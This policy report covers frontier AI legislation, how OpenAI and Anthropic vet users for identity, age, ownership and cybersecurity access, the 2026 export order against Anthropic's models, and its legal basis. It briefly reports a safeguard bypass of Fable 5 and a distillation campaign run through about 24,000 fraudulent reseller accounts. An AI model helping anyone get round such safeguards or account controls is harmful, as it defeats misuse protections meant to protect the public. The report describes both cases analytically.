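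Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture". The worry is that established companies want rules that they can afford but smaller rivals can't. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) also reported an unfavorable reception outside Anthropic.

Amodei's essay partly answers this by noting that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators without waiting for a law. Whether rules would shut out competitors depends on how Congress writes them. The original FRONTIER Act's most expensive duty, hiring a licensed verifier, applies only to companies with more than $5 billion in revenue over three years, so it would burden Anthropic but not a new rival. Requiring a licence for every advanced model could instead favour large companies, which can survive a six-month wait for approval more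 easily than startups can.

Some safety advocates think Anthropic has sought too little regulation. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz said the leaked draft showed that Anthropic was more worried about enforcement against itself than about whether the government could enforce rules against everyone. The November essay partly addresses that criticism, but it outlines principles, while the draft was legislative text.

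Advocates also disagree about how much the government should do itself. Policy Gradients defends the original FRONTIER Act for relying on licensed specialists, whose methods can change as models do, and for letting the Commerce Department step in only when a risk is imminent. Government evaluators like those SAFE proposes would not depend on the developer for fees, but the government would have to compete with AI companies for experts.

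An emergency order under the original FRONTIER Act would bind the developer, its affiliates and people who knowingly act with them, and by default it would cover modified versions of the model. It would apparently not bind a stranger who had already downloaded an open-weight model, and no order could recall every copy. Any useful check on an open-weight model therefore has to happen before release. The bill gives releasing weights as an example of a change that can require a new risk assessment.

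That could make officials more cautious about open models than about those available only through an API. Lehane warned against something similar on OpenAI's behalf. The bill's size thresholds limit the effect. An open-weight developer that spends less than $1 billion over three years would have to publish a model report and report incidents, but would not need an auditor or a verifier.

### The chances of a federal law

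*Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in September that senators expected none of that month's AI safety bills to advance. Later that month, Trump still opposed federal legislation, and House Speaker Mike Johnson said technological change had made an earlier House task force's proposals obsolete. Trump told reporters it was very hard for outsiders to "get into these models" because they were so complex.

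The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill not passed by then will lapse. Democrats take control in January, which may help the newer bills because most of their sponsors are Democrats. The bills would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override a veto.

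## How developers verify and sort their users

None of the three state laws requires a developer to check who its customers are, and the EU's Code of Practice only suggests vetted access as one possible safeguard. OpenAI and Anthropic still ask some users for a government ID and a selfie, and both keep their strongest hacking capabilities for customers who can show they do legitimate security work.

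### Four separate questions

Companies use what people often group together as "ID checks" to try to answer four different questions, and the answer to one helps very little with the others.

| Question | Usual evidence | Who could still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Is this a real person? | Government photo ID, live selfie | A criminal with a genuine passport |
| Who owns the customer? | Company and ownership records | An employee who plans to misuse the model |
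| Is the purpose legitimate? | Description of the work, professional credentials, client references | A qualified security tester who also breaks into systems without permission |
| Is the user an adult? | Date of birth, or an age estimated from a selfie | Any adult, whatever they intend |

Anthropic's privacy policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026, covers age and identity checks in a single passage, making the two easy to confuse. Biometric Update's *Update on identity, age verification for Claude prompts user pushback* pointed out that the policy did not explain which "certain circumstances" would lead to a request for documents.

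### Identity checks

Anthropic started checking some users' identities in April 2026. Its *Identity verification on Claude* says a user may be asked to verify their identity when trying to use certain capabilities, during a routine integrity check, or for other safety and compliance reasons. According to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026), a spokesperson said in June that the checks applied to a small subset of users whose accounts Anthropic had flagged but not banned, and gave them a way to appeal instead of losing the account. That description is narrower than the published one, so an ordinary user can't easily tell whether to expect a check.

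The user has to photograph an original, physical document such as a passport, driving licence or national identity card. Anthropic refuses scans, photocopies, digital licences and student cards, and may also ask for a live selfie. An outside firm, Persona Identities, runs the check and holds the images. Anthropic's staff can view the records on Persona's platform, for instance to review an appeal, but Anthropic says it does not copy them.

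Most people should finish verification in under five minutes. Someone who fails gets several more attempts and can then ask Anthropic to review the case. Anthropic may still ban verified users for repeated misuse, for signing up from an unsupported country or for being under 18. Banned users can appeal to the company's safeguards team.

Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025) reported that OpenAI began with businesses, introducing a "Verified Organization" status in April 2025 that unlocked its most advanced models on the API. Each ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days. OpenAI's current rules, set out in *API Organization Verification*, let a person verify only one account or organisation, and OpenAI may block access if they try more than once.

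OpenAI now asks for identity verification, business verification or both, depending on the product. For business verification, a company gives its legal name and address. OpenAI may also ask for a tax or registration number and proof that the applicant is authorized to act for the company. It may check these details against official records and screen the company for compliance risks.

A customer that fails a check usually loses less at OpenAI than at Anthropic, because it keeps the access it already had. But mistakes look harder to correct at OpenAI, which says that nobody can manually override a result and that it won't give further details about a decision. It offers retries or appeals only in some cases.

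### Ownership and age

Some restrictions depend on who a user works for and who owns that employer, which a passport does not show. In September 2025, Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) barred sales to organisations controlled by companies from places where Anthropic does not sell its models, such as China, wherever the customer operates. The ban includes any firm more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by such companies.

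In a hypothetical case, a Chinese company owns 60% of a Singapore holding company, which owns 60% of a German software firm. The Chinese company's indirect share of the German firm is only 36% (60% of 60%). But it controls the holding company, which controls the German firm, so Anthropic's broader wording about control would probably still bar the German firm. The firm's staff could all have German passports and pass an identity check.

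The rule was expensive for a voluntary measure. An executive put the effect on revenue in "the low hundreds of millions of dollars", according to Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025). Anthropic's announcement didn't explain how it would find out who owned a customer, which banks have found difficult for decades.

Age checks serve a different purpose, protecting children, and can work with much less information. Anthropic requires users of its consumer product to be 18. If it suspects that someone is younger, it disables the account until the person passes a check by another outside firm, Yoti. According to Anthropic's *Age assurance on Claude*, Yoti can estimate age from a selfie without any document, deletes the images as soon as it has checked them, and gives Anthropic only a pass or a fail. Anthropic also uses the ages that app stores pass on under new laws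 in some US states, according to its *Minimum age requirement access restriction*.

OpenAI lets teenagers use ChatGPT but gives them extra protections. It predicts a user's age from signals such as the topics they discuss and the times of day they are active, according to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*. If the system mistakes an adult for a teenager, the adult can keep using the restricted version or prove their age by submitting an ID or selfie to Persona, which deletes it within seven days.

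### OpenAI's trusted access for cybersecurity

Purpose is the hardest of the four questions, because defenders and attackers often need the same help. OpenAI addresses this with a scheme called Trusted Access for Cyber. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (OpenAI, May 2026) described three levels of access. Everyone got GPT-5.5 with its standard safeguards. Approved defenders got the same model with fewer refusals, for work such as analysing malware or checking that a software fix works. A smaller group could preview GPT-5.5-Cyber, which would also help with authorised penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses).

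OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less than GPT-5.5, and did not intend it to be much more capable. Vetting therefore determined how much of an existing capability a customer could use. Someone approved by mistake would be able to use much more of that capability, even though the underlying model was already generally available.

Applicants tell OpenAI about their organisation, their experience and the work they want to do. According to OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber*, the company also considers how much the applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more widely, and a large contract does not guarantee approval. Approved users may test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test. They may not resell the access or build it into products for their customers.

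Since 1 June 2026, individuals using the most permissive models have also had to turn on phishing-resistant account protection. An attacker who steals an approved user's login gets that user's access without being vetted.

### Project Glasswing and Anthropic's access tiers

Anthropic began with a much smaller group that it chose itself. In April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws. It withheld the model from the public and gave access to large technology and finance companies, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. In *Claude Project Glasswing*, Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits for the work.

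Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing in June, in more than 15 countries and in industries such as power, water and healthcare. It estimated that, for most of the partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic said it was restricting the model because neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release. It also thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need such capabilities eventually, far more than it could select individually.

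Anthropic's partial solution was to separate the public Fable models from the restricted Mythos models. In December 2026, the newest restricted model, Mythos 5.2, was open only to customers that Anthropic had vetted for cybersecurity or biology, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Approval for one field does not loosen the safeguards in the other.

Security teams now apply through Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which has had three tiers since October. The terms below come from *Cyber Verification Program* (Anthropic, 2026).

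| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main work | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, confirming flaws | Authorised penetration testing, developing offensive tools | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
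| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

When a penetration-testing firm applies for Red Team Access, an administrator verifies the business and describes its work. The firm then needs one strong piece of evidence in its own name, such as a recognised testing accreditation or public credit for finding a flaw. A firm without such evidence can instead show that it has existed for at least a year, advertises its services publicly, employs at least two certified testers and has done recent work for a client.

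The firm must also attest to six security measures, including background checks and company-controlled devices. For much of the other evidence, Anthropic asks for links it can check independently, but an attestation depends mostly on the applicant's honesty.

If Anthropic met its targets, the firm would have Defense Access by 9 December and Red Team Access by 21 December. It could then use the model on its own systems, but its whole business is testing clients' systems, which requires a separate approval. That approval takes about another week, so client work could start around 28 December. Clients could receive finished reports but could not prompt the model or see its raw output.

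Monitoring continues after approval. Anthropic requires participants to let it retain data to check for misuse, by default for 30 days for Mythos models. Some customers with an existing exemption can have none retained. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at any time, and rejected applicants can reapply after seven days.

An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* page gave more detail on why an organisation might not qualify. Anthropic considers whether a government could compel the organisation to hand over its access, and is more cautious about those that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. So an applicant's country and clients can count against it even if its own work is harmless. The US government also takes part in reviewing every new application for Specialized Access, though existing Glasswing members moved into that tier without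 new approval for current models.

Some customers can benefit from a model without going through any of this vetting. Anthropic announced in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* that it has put Mythos 5 into security products and its own code-scanning service. A company can have its code scanned and receive suggested fixes without getting an unrestricted model to use as it likes. This seems a good arrangement for the many organisations that need secure software but have no security researchers.

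### The 24,000 fraudulent accounts

The best public evidence of what account controls miss comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026). Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for training their own models. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

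Anthropic did not sell Claude in China, and its ownership rule had been in place since September. But the companies bought access through resellers that ran large networks of accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the companies' requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it.

The totals average about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy legitimate customer could easily produce. The number varied widely between campaigns, since Moonshot used only hundreds of accounts. Many requests were also harmless when read one at a time. Anthropic found the campaigns by looking for patterns across accounts, such as shared payment methods and coordinated timing, and caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still going on.

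Anthropic is describing its own competitors here, in a post that also argues for export controls on chips, so it had reasons to make the problem look serious. Anthropic said it had "high confidence" in each attribution. Its counts of accounts and exchanges are probably more reliable than its conclusions about how much the other companies' progress depended on them.

The case came to light two months before Anthropic introduced document checks, so it does not show that such checks fail. Limiting each ID to one account would have forced a network of 20,000 accounts to find 20,000 usable identities. But it would not have stopped a reseller from serving many hidden customers through one genuine account, which is why the trusted-access schemes restrict resale.

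The case raises another concern for such schemes, because impostors can target the routes meant to make access easier for deserving users. Anthropic said that fraudsters had most often exploited the routes it offered to educational users, startups and security research programmes, and it tightened verification for all three.

### How many people a check gets wrong

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gives error rates on its verification pages, but invented figures show why even a fairly accurate check can cause trouble. Suppose 1,000,000 people apply for access and 100 of them are malicious. The check stops 90% of the malicious applicants and wrongly refuses 2% of the rest:

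malicious applicants stopped = 0.90 × 100 = 90

legitimate applicants refused = 0.02 × 999,900 = 19,998

The company refuses about 20,000 innocent people to stop 90 malicious ones, and another 10 malicious people still get access. Fewer than one in 200 of the people it refuses are malicious, so a refusal is very weak evidence of malice.

The usual reply is to check people only when they ask for the riskiest capabilities. Suppose 20,000 of the million users want advanced hacking help, including 80 of the malicious users. The last row below assumes that judging a person's purpose produces five times as many wrongful refusals. This is plausible because judging purpose is harder than matching a face to a passport.

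| Invented case | Malicious stopped | Malicious let through | Legitimate refused | Legitimate refused for each malicious one stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check everyone, 2% wrongly refused | 90 | 10 | 19,998 | 222 |
| Check only for risky capabilities, 2% wrongly refused | 72 | 8 | 398 | 5.5 |
| Check only for risky capabilities, 10% wrongly refused | 72 | 8 | 1,992 | 28 |

Narrow checks do far better, even with the higher error rate. The other 20 malicious people go unchecked, but they get only the ordinary model with its safeguards on. A wrongly refused applicant loses less, because they can still use that model. The two companies' cybersecurity schemes already work this way. For example, Anthropic tells customers that they don't need its programme to review their own code or patch known flaws.

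The figures flatter the check in one respect, which is that they give each attacker a single attempt. If a malicious applicant had an independent 10% chance of success each time, three applications would raise the chance to about 27%:

1 − 0.9³ = 0.271

Real attempts are not independent, since a reviewer can compare a new application with the old one. But a company that lets people reapply after a week needs to make that comparison. If an approved applicant is a reseller, many more people could get access than the company approved.

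### Privacy

Many of the complaints have focused on Persona. In February 2026, researchers found nearly 2,500 files of the firm's code openly accessible on a server that the US government had authorised. Fortune (2026) reported that the files showed Persona's software could perform 269 checks, including comparing faces with watchlists and looking for negative media coverage. Persona replied that this part of its system had never held customer data or served federal customers, according to Malwarebytes' *Age verification vendor Persona left frontend exposed, researchers say*. Neither report contains evidence that anyone's passport leaked.

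Users also objected to the investor Peter Thiel's links to Persona. Founders Fund, which Thiel co-founded, has invested in both Persona and Anthropic. Persona's chief operating officer said Thiel had no role in running the company.

How long companies keep the images is a more practical worry. Anthropic sets Persona's retention limits, but CyberInsider found that its privacy policy gave no period for IDs, selfies or face templates (measurements of a person's face). A user's post on OpenAI's forum, *We need to talk about org verification*, quoted terms under which Persona could keep face-scan data for up to three years after a person's last contact with it. OpenAI's seven-day limit for age checks suggests that much shorter periods are possible, though a company may need to keep records longer to spot someone applying under several names. PPC Land noted that the EU and Illinois regulate face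 templates more strictly than ordinary personal data.

Anthropic says that it uses verification data only to confirm who people are and never to train its models. It also lets Persona use the data to improve fraud prevention. Yoti's pass-or-fail method gives a developer the result of a check without revealing the evidence, and it might also work for checking that an applicant is a real person. It would work less well for checking a customer's purpose, because the developer has to understand what the customer does.

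### People without the right documents

Legitimate users may lack an unexpired, physical photo ID from a country on the company's list. In *Requesting Staff Assistance*, another post on OpenAI's forum, an independent developer wrote that a Taiwanese identity card in Chinese had failed to match an account in English, and that the system had then locked before the developer could try a passport. In *Organization Verification Policy*, a user asked whether Russian documents would be acceptable from someone who lived elsewhere. These individual posts don't show how common such problems are, but a company with customers around the world can expect difficulties with cards in other scripts.

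Checks on a user's purpose exclude different people. A self-taught researcher can get Defense Access from Anthropic but nothing higher, and a testing firm that opened six months ago may have to wait unless it already has an accreditation or a published finding. Such rules could burden small firms much more than they did the companies in Glasswing's first group. Accepting several kinds of evidence helps, as does giving people a lower tier while they wait. Having a human reviewer who can correct obvious mistakes would probably help most, so OpenAI's refusal to override results is hard to defend.

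### Attackers who use another model

An attacker who fails a check can look for another model, and nobody checks who runs an open-weight model. In June 2026 Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, and that they might release them without safeguards against misuse. That period began this month. If the prediction is right, vetting the users of models that capable will soon inconvenience defenders while doing little to stop attackers.

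The best reply is that a delay can have lasting benefits, because a flaw that defenders fix during their head start stays fixed when attackers get a similar model. Glasswing's first partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws within about two months. But attackers can still use any flaw that hasn't been fixed, and Anthropic said in June that the bottleneck was now verifying, disclosing and patching the large numbers of flaws that such models can find.

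Any head start that vetting gives defenders is temporary, so developers should raise the threshold for vetting as open models improve, and stop vetting people for capabilities that anyone can download. The argument for a head start is weaker in biology, where defenders have nothing like a software patch that they can send out in days. Vetting for biological capabilities is most useful while no comparable open-weight model exists, and a single careless release could end that period.

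## Government orders and rules on who may use a model

No law written for frontier models in the United States or the EU requires developers to vet their users. In June 2026, however, the US government ordered Anthropic to keep its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from foreigners who had no licence, and asked OpenAI to release its newest model, GPT-5.6, to a small group first. The Commerce Department withdrew the Anthropic order after 18 days, and no court ruled on whether it was lawful.

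### The order of 12 June

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and the less restricted Mythos 5 to selected security partners. Amazon researchers then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, and the government learned of their report.

Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 pm Eastern Time on Friday 12 June. HSF Kramer reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply. The letter's main demand was that Anthropic get a licence before transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to Bloomberg, which saw a copy (*Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, News Times, 2026). Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for breaches, according to Reuters (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*,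 Dawn, 2026).

The export rules broadly define a foreign person as anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, or any organisation not incorporated in the United States. A French engineer could therefore have kept using Fable 5 with a green card, but not with a work visa. Anthropic described the order as covering "any foreign national", which does not make this distinction.

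Anthropic could not reliably determine users' nationalities in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans whom the order did not restrict. Its other models stayed available.

The two sides disagreed about how serious the problem was. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said a trusted partner of both sides had demonstrated the bypass and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. According to Rozenshtein, Sacks called the result the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic replied that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, essentially asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws.

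Anthropic later tested other models on the examples in Amazon's report. Many less capable models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could also write the report's one working demonstration of an attack. Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but if the finding is right, a foreign intelligence service had little to gain from this technique.

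The government had a better reason to worry about Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards to bypass. According to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026), US officials were concerned that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners with close links to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. Banning every foreigner was a very broad way to address a concern about which organisations had access.

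### How access came back

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on 15 June and kept negotiating for the next two weeks. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts had already asked the administration to lift the restrictions. On 18 June four members of Congress from both parties asked Lutnick in writing what evidence the department had, whether unrestricted models had the same capability, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

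On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter that allowed more than 100 US institutions, named in an annex, to use Mythos 5. The permission also covered foreign employees of those institutions and of Anthropic. The letter did not mention Fable 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that controls stayed in place for every organisation the administration had not approved.

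The table shows who needed a licence at each stage. The users are hypothetical.

| User | From 12 June | From 26 June | From 30 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| US citizen using Fable 5 | No licence needed, but Anthropic had shut the model off | Same | None needed |
| Canadian employee of a listed US bank using Mythos 5 | Licence needed | None needed | None needed |
| The same employee using Fable 5 | Licence needed | Licence needed | None needed |
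| Anthropic researcher on a work visa using Mythos 5 | Licence needed | None needed | None needed |
| The same researcher using Fable 5 | Licence needed | Licence needed | None needed |
| Canadian law firm using Fable 5 | Licence needed | Licence needed | None needed |

For four days, Anthropic's foreign researchers could apparently work without a licence on the less restricted version of the model, but not on the version with stronger safeguards. This was probably an oversight in a letter that officials negotiated quickly.

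Lutnick withdrew all the controls on 30 June. The announcement, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, referred to an evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The company had also promised the government earlier access to future models and faster warnings about misuse. It restored both models on 1 July, after 19 days.

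### What an "is informed" letter can do

An "is informed" letter takes effect immediately, without the public notice and comment that a general rule usually requires. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that BIS has mostly used such letters for exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, where they name particular counterparties. These letters have often come before broader public restrictions.

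Issuing such a letter also requires little procedure inside the government. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the Anthropic letter and had not needed to, according to S&P Global (2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications, but they do not have to approve a letter that imposes a licence requirement.

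Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two provisions Lutnick relied on. The first, a section of the export regulations, lets BIS require a licence for any item the regulations cover if there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in certain countries, such as China and Russia. The second, in the Export Control Reform Act, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the Commerce Department had never used that power before.

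Neither provision fits the order well. The military intelligence rule concerns particular countries, but the order covered Canadians and Germans as well as Russians. Mayer Brown accepted that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but called a worldwide licence requirement on those grounds unprecedented. The statute requires an interagency and public notice process for the emerging-technology provision, and the members of Congress asked whether the department had followed that process.

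### Whether using a model remotely is an export

An export licence requirement can only restrict exports, so the order's legality depends on what Anthropic sends abroad when a customer in Toronto types a prompt. Rozenshtein distinguishes three things the government might be trying to control: the model's weights, its dangerous outputs, and any access to the running model.

Export controls are easiest to apply to model weights, since sending weights abroad looks like an ordinary export of technology. But API customers never receive the weights, so a control on weights would not affect ordinary use.

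Outputs do reach the customer, and the regulations define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use another item, so a model's instructions for building a controlled hacking tool might qualify. But Lutnick's letter required a licence for the models themselves and did not identify any controlled items that their outputs would help make. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that most of these outputs did not exist yet, and BIS has said that potential access to technology does not count as releasing it. The order would also require the same licence for a bread recipe as for a working attack on a power grid, which is hard to reconcile with a theory about dangerous information.

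The remaining question is whether access, which the order restricted in practice, counts as an export. The best argument that it does not is BIS's own advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014. In these, BIS said that using software in the cloud is not an export if the customer receives no technology or source code. Companies have relied on them for years, and the opinions were still on the BIS website when Mayer Brown wrote about the order at the end of June.

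The department could answer that a customer who asks enough questions can copy much of a model's ability by training another model on the answers, a technique called distillation. Anthropic itself had accused three Chinese companies of doing this. If export controls are meant to keep a capability out of foreign hands, they should arguably treat copying it through millions of answers the same as transferring the model file.

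The Harvard Law Review essay answers the distillation argument by comparing models to ordinary software. A programmer can sometimes reconstruct source code from the version that a computer runs, but giving that version to a foreigner in the United States does not count as a deemed export under the rules. If the possibility of laborious reconstruction does not trigger the deemed export rule for software, it is hard to see why it should for a model. The distillation argument would also support a limit on bulk use better than a ban on one person asking one question.

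The essay suggests that Anthropic could also invoke an exception for software that is already widely available. This defence seems weaker, because the public could use Fable 5 but not obtain a copy, and Mythos 5 was never generally available.

Congress has also acted as if BIS lacks this power. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate foreigners' remote access to items covered by the export rules. The bill was still pending at the end of June. If it became law, BIS would clearly have the power to regulate remote access, but the government would still have to show that a model is an item covered by those rules.

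The legal case for the order looks weakest for ordinary API customers in friendly countries, who were probably most of the foreigners affected. Rozenshtein's early description of the authority as "plausible" is fair for the model weights. He thought a ban on all foreign use would require the department to show that Anthropic's safeguards were inadequate, which was what the two sides disagreed about.

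### Staff inside the United States

The deemed-export rule matters more for a developer's employees than for its customers. Under the rule, a person's country is the one where they most recently gained citizenship or permanent residency.

If a developer gives model weights to an engineer in San Francisco who was born in China, later became a Canadian citizen and now works on a US visa, it has arguably exported them to Canada. A control aimed only at China would not require a licence for this. The June order covered every foreign person, so the engineer's country made no difference, but it would not have applied if the engineer had a green card.

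This part of the order has a stronger legal basis, because employees who work directly with weights have the technology itself. It could also harm the developer most. Rozenshtein pointed out that a control on weights could lock out some of the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the problem, and would make it harder for American companies to hire foreign talent in the longer term. The 26 June letter exempted Anthropic's foreign employees for Mythos 5, which partly addressed this concern.

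Customers would have had the same problem on a smaller scale. A US company with an office in Vancouver, or with one visa holder on its security team, would have had to keep those employees from using the model.

### The Legion lawsuit

Anthropic did not challenge the order in court, but one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, an American legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued the government in Washington on 23 June. It asked the court to cancel the order and said losing access had done "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm to its business, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

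According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), Legion argued that the government had gone beyond what the Export Control Reform Act and other statutes allow, and that Fable 5 and its outputs were "informational materials". Congress has exempted such materials from controls imposed under a separate law on economic emergencies, partly to preserve free access to information. The second argument would matter more if the government tried again with sanctions instead of export controls.

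Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, before a judge had decided the question it raised. In Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), Legion's lawyer Diana Shutzer said that question was whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". Legion sued 11 days after the order, and the department withdrew the order a week later, so another short order could easily end before a court rules.

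### The staggered release of GPT-5.6

Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI received a request rather than an order. On 25 June, Politico and others reported that the administration had asked the company to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, beginning with a smaller group of approved organisations. OpenAI did so on 26 June, the day Lutnick partly reopened access to Mythos 5.

OpenAI said it had shown the model's capabilities to the government beforehand and was starting with partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", according to a statement that Mayer Brown quotes without naming the developer. Semafor made a stronger claim, calling the partners "government-approved". OpenAI's statement doesn't make clear whether officials could remove partners from the list or were only told who was on it.

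OpenAI presented the limited release as a short-term step towards broader availability within weeks. Axios reported that the company also considered such government reviews unsustainable. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, also wrote that the government had asked for the limit. None of these accounts mentions a licence requirement or any other legal instrument, so the request belongs with the government demands that have no clear legal basis. Executive Order 14409 invites developers to work with officials to choose "trusted partners" for early access, but participation is voluntary.

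OpenAI still had good reason to agree, since Anthropic's models had been offline for two weeks. Kessler made the connection explicit in July, telling the House committee that companies now knew that if they did not follow the voluntary route, BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

A request like this is much easier to carry out than the June order. OpenAI only had to switch the model on for a short list of organisations it already knew, whereas Anthropic had to find and exclude every foreigner among a very large number of existing users. The government will cause far less disruption if it agrees on a list before release than if it bans a category of people afterwards.

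### Standing rules and bills

The Commerce Department has not turned the June order into a general rule. BIS (2026) announced the department's November rule on remote access as a measure on advanced chips and servers, and it does not regulate who may send prompts to a model. Morrison Foerster notes that the same rule took model weights off the control list. BIS could still send another letter, because the military intelligence provision can apply to any item under the export rules, listed or not. Mayer Brown suggested that BIS could instead publish technical criteria for worrying models in a temporary control category, which would at least let developers see in advance whether a model was affected.

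Sanctions law already restricts some customers, regardless of the frontier laws. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia, for example, cover certain cloud-based services, according to the Harvard Law Review essay. But these rules concern sanctioned countries and people, and do not require a developer to ask how an ordinary customer plans to use a powerful model.

The EU's Code of Practice lists an API limited to vetted users as one example of how a company could stage access to a risky model. A signatory can choose other safeguards if they reduce the risk enough. The AI Office could press a company to vet users if it found those safeguards inadequate. Any such demand would have to be based on the model's risks, unlike the June order, which was based on users' nationality.

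The main federal bills on frontier AI focus on the models and mostly leave customer vetting to developers. The July FRONTIER Act would not require developers to verify their customers' identities, though the Commerce Secretary might conceivably use an emergency order to limit a dangerous model to certain users. The announced measures in the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act don't include customer checks either.

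| Measure | What it requires about users | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Order to Anthropic, 12 June | A licence before any foreign person gets Fable 5 or Mythos 5 | Withdrawn on 30 June |
| Request to OpenAI on GPT-5.6 | First release to a small group known to the government | Informal and temporary |
| Executive Order 14409 | Developers and officials may choose early users together | Voluntary |
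| EU Code of Practice | Vetted access is one possible safeguard | Voluntary code under a binding law |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | No customer checks, but large developers must keep promises in their frameworks | California in force, the others starting in 2027 and 2028 |
| Remote Access Security Act | BIS could regulate foreigners' remote access | Bill; the House passed it in January |
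| FRONTIER, SAFE and MONITOR bills | No general duty to verify customers | Bills or drafts |

### What developers need to know about their users

A frontier developer now has to be ready to separate its users by nationality, location and ownership within hours, although no standing rule requires this. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, Greenberg Traurig advised developers and their customers to consider internal controls based on users' nationality. Anthropic changed its privacy policy during the dispute to let it collect citizenship and nationality data, which HSF Kramer took to be an effort to comply.

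A developer cannot gather this information after an order arrives. Anthropic said it had deployed Fable 5 to "hundreds of millions of people". If it had 200 million users and 90 minutes to check them, it would have needed to verify about 37,000 people a second:

200,000,000 ÷ 5,400 seconds ≈ 37,000 per second

Checking everyone in advance would mean holding identity documents for a huge number of people, most of whom will never ask the model for anything dangerous. It would be more proportionate to let customers verify their status voluntarily, starting with businesses and critical services that cannot go without access. If another order came, the developer could keep serving verified customers and suspend the rest. A hospital in Ohio, for example, could keep its access even if the developer had not verified users in other countries.

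Each of the three facts needs different evidence. A passport shows nationality, but a foreigner with a green card must also prove that status, or the developer will exclude someone the order allows. An IP address suggests where a user is, but it can be disguised and does not show nationality. Proving ownership requires company records, which may come from several countries. For a business account, the developer also needs to know which of the customer's employees use the model, since an American company can employ foreigners.

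None of this would reliably identify the people the June order supposedly targeted. A foreign intelligence service could work through an American front company or a recruited US citizen, while the order cut off Canadian lawyers and Anthropic's own engineers. Reddie (2026) observed in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that controls on use turn companies into gatekeepers who must monitor users and judge their intent. Nationality is a poor substitute for intent, though the government may have chosen it because it is easier to check.

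Developers that sell access through cloud companies also depend on those companies to carry out a government order. When Anthropic reopened Fable 5 on its own services on 1 July, it could only promise customers who use the model through cloud companies that access would return as quickly as possible. Such developers need cloud partners that can determine which users are allowed access as quickly as the developers can, and contracts that require them to do so.

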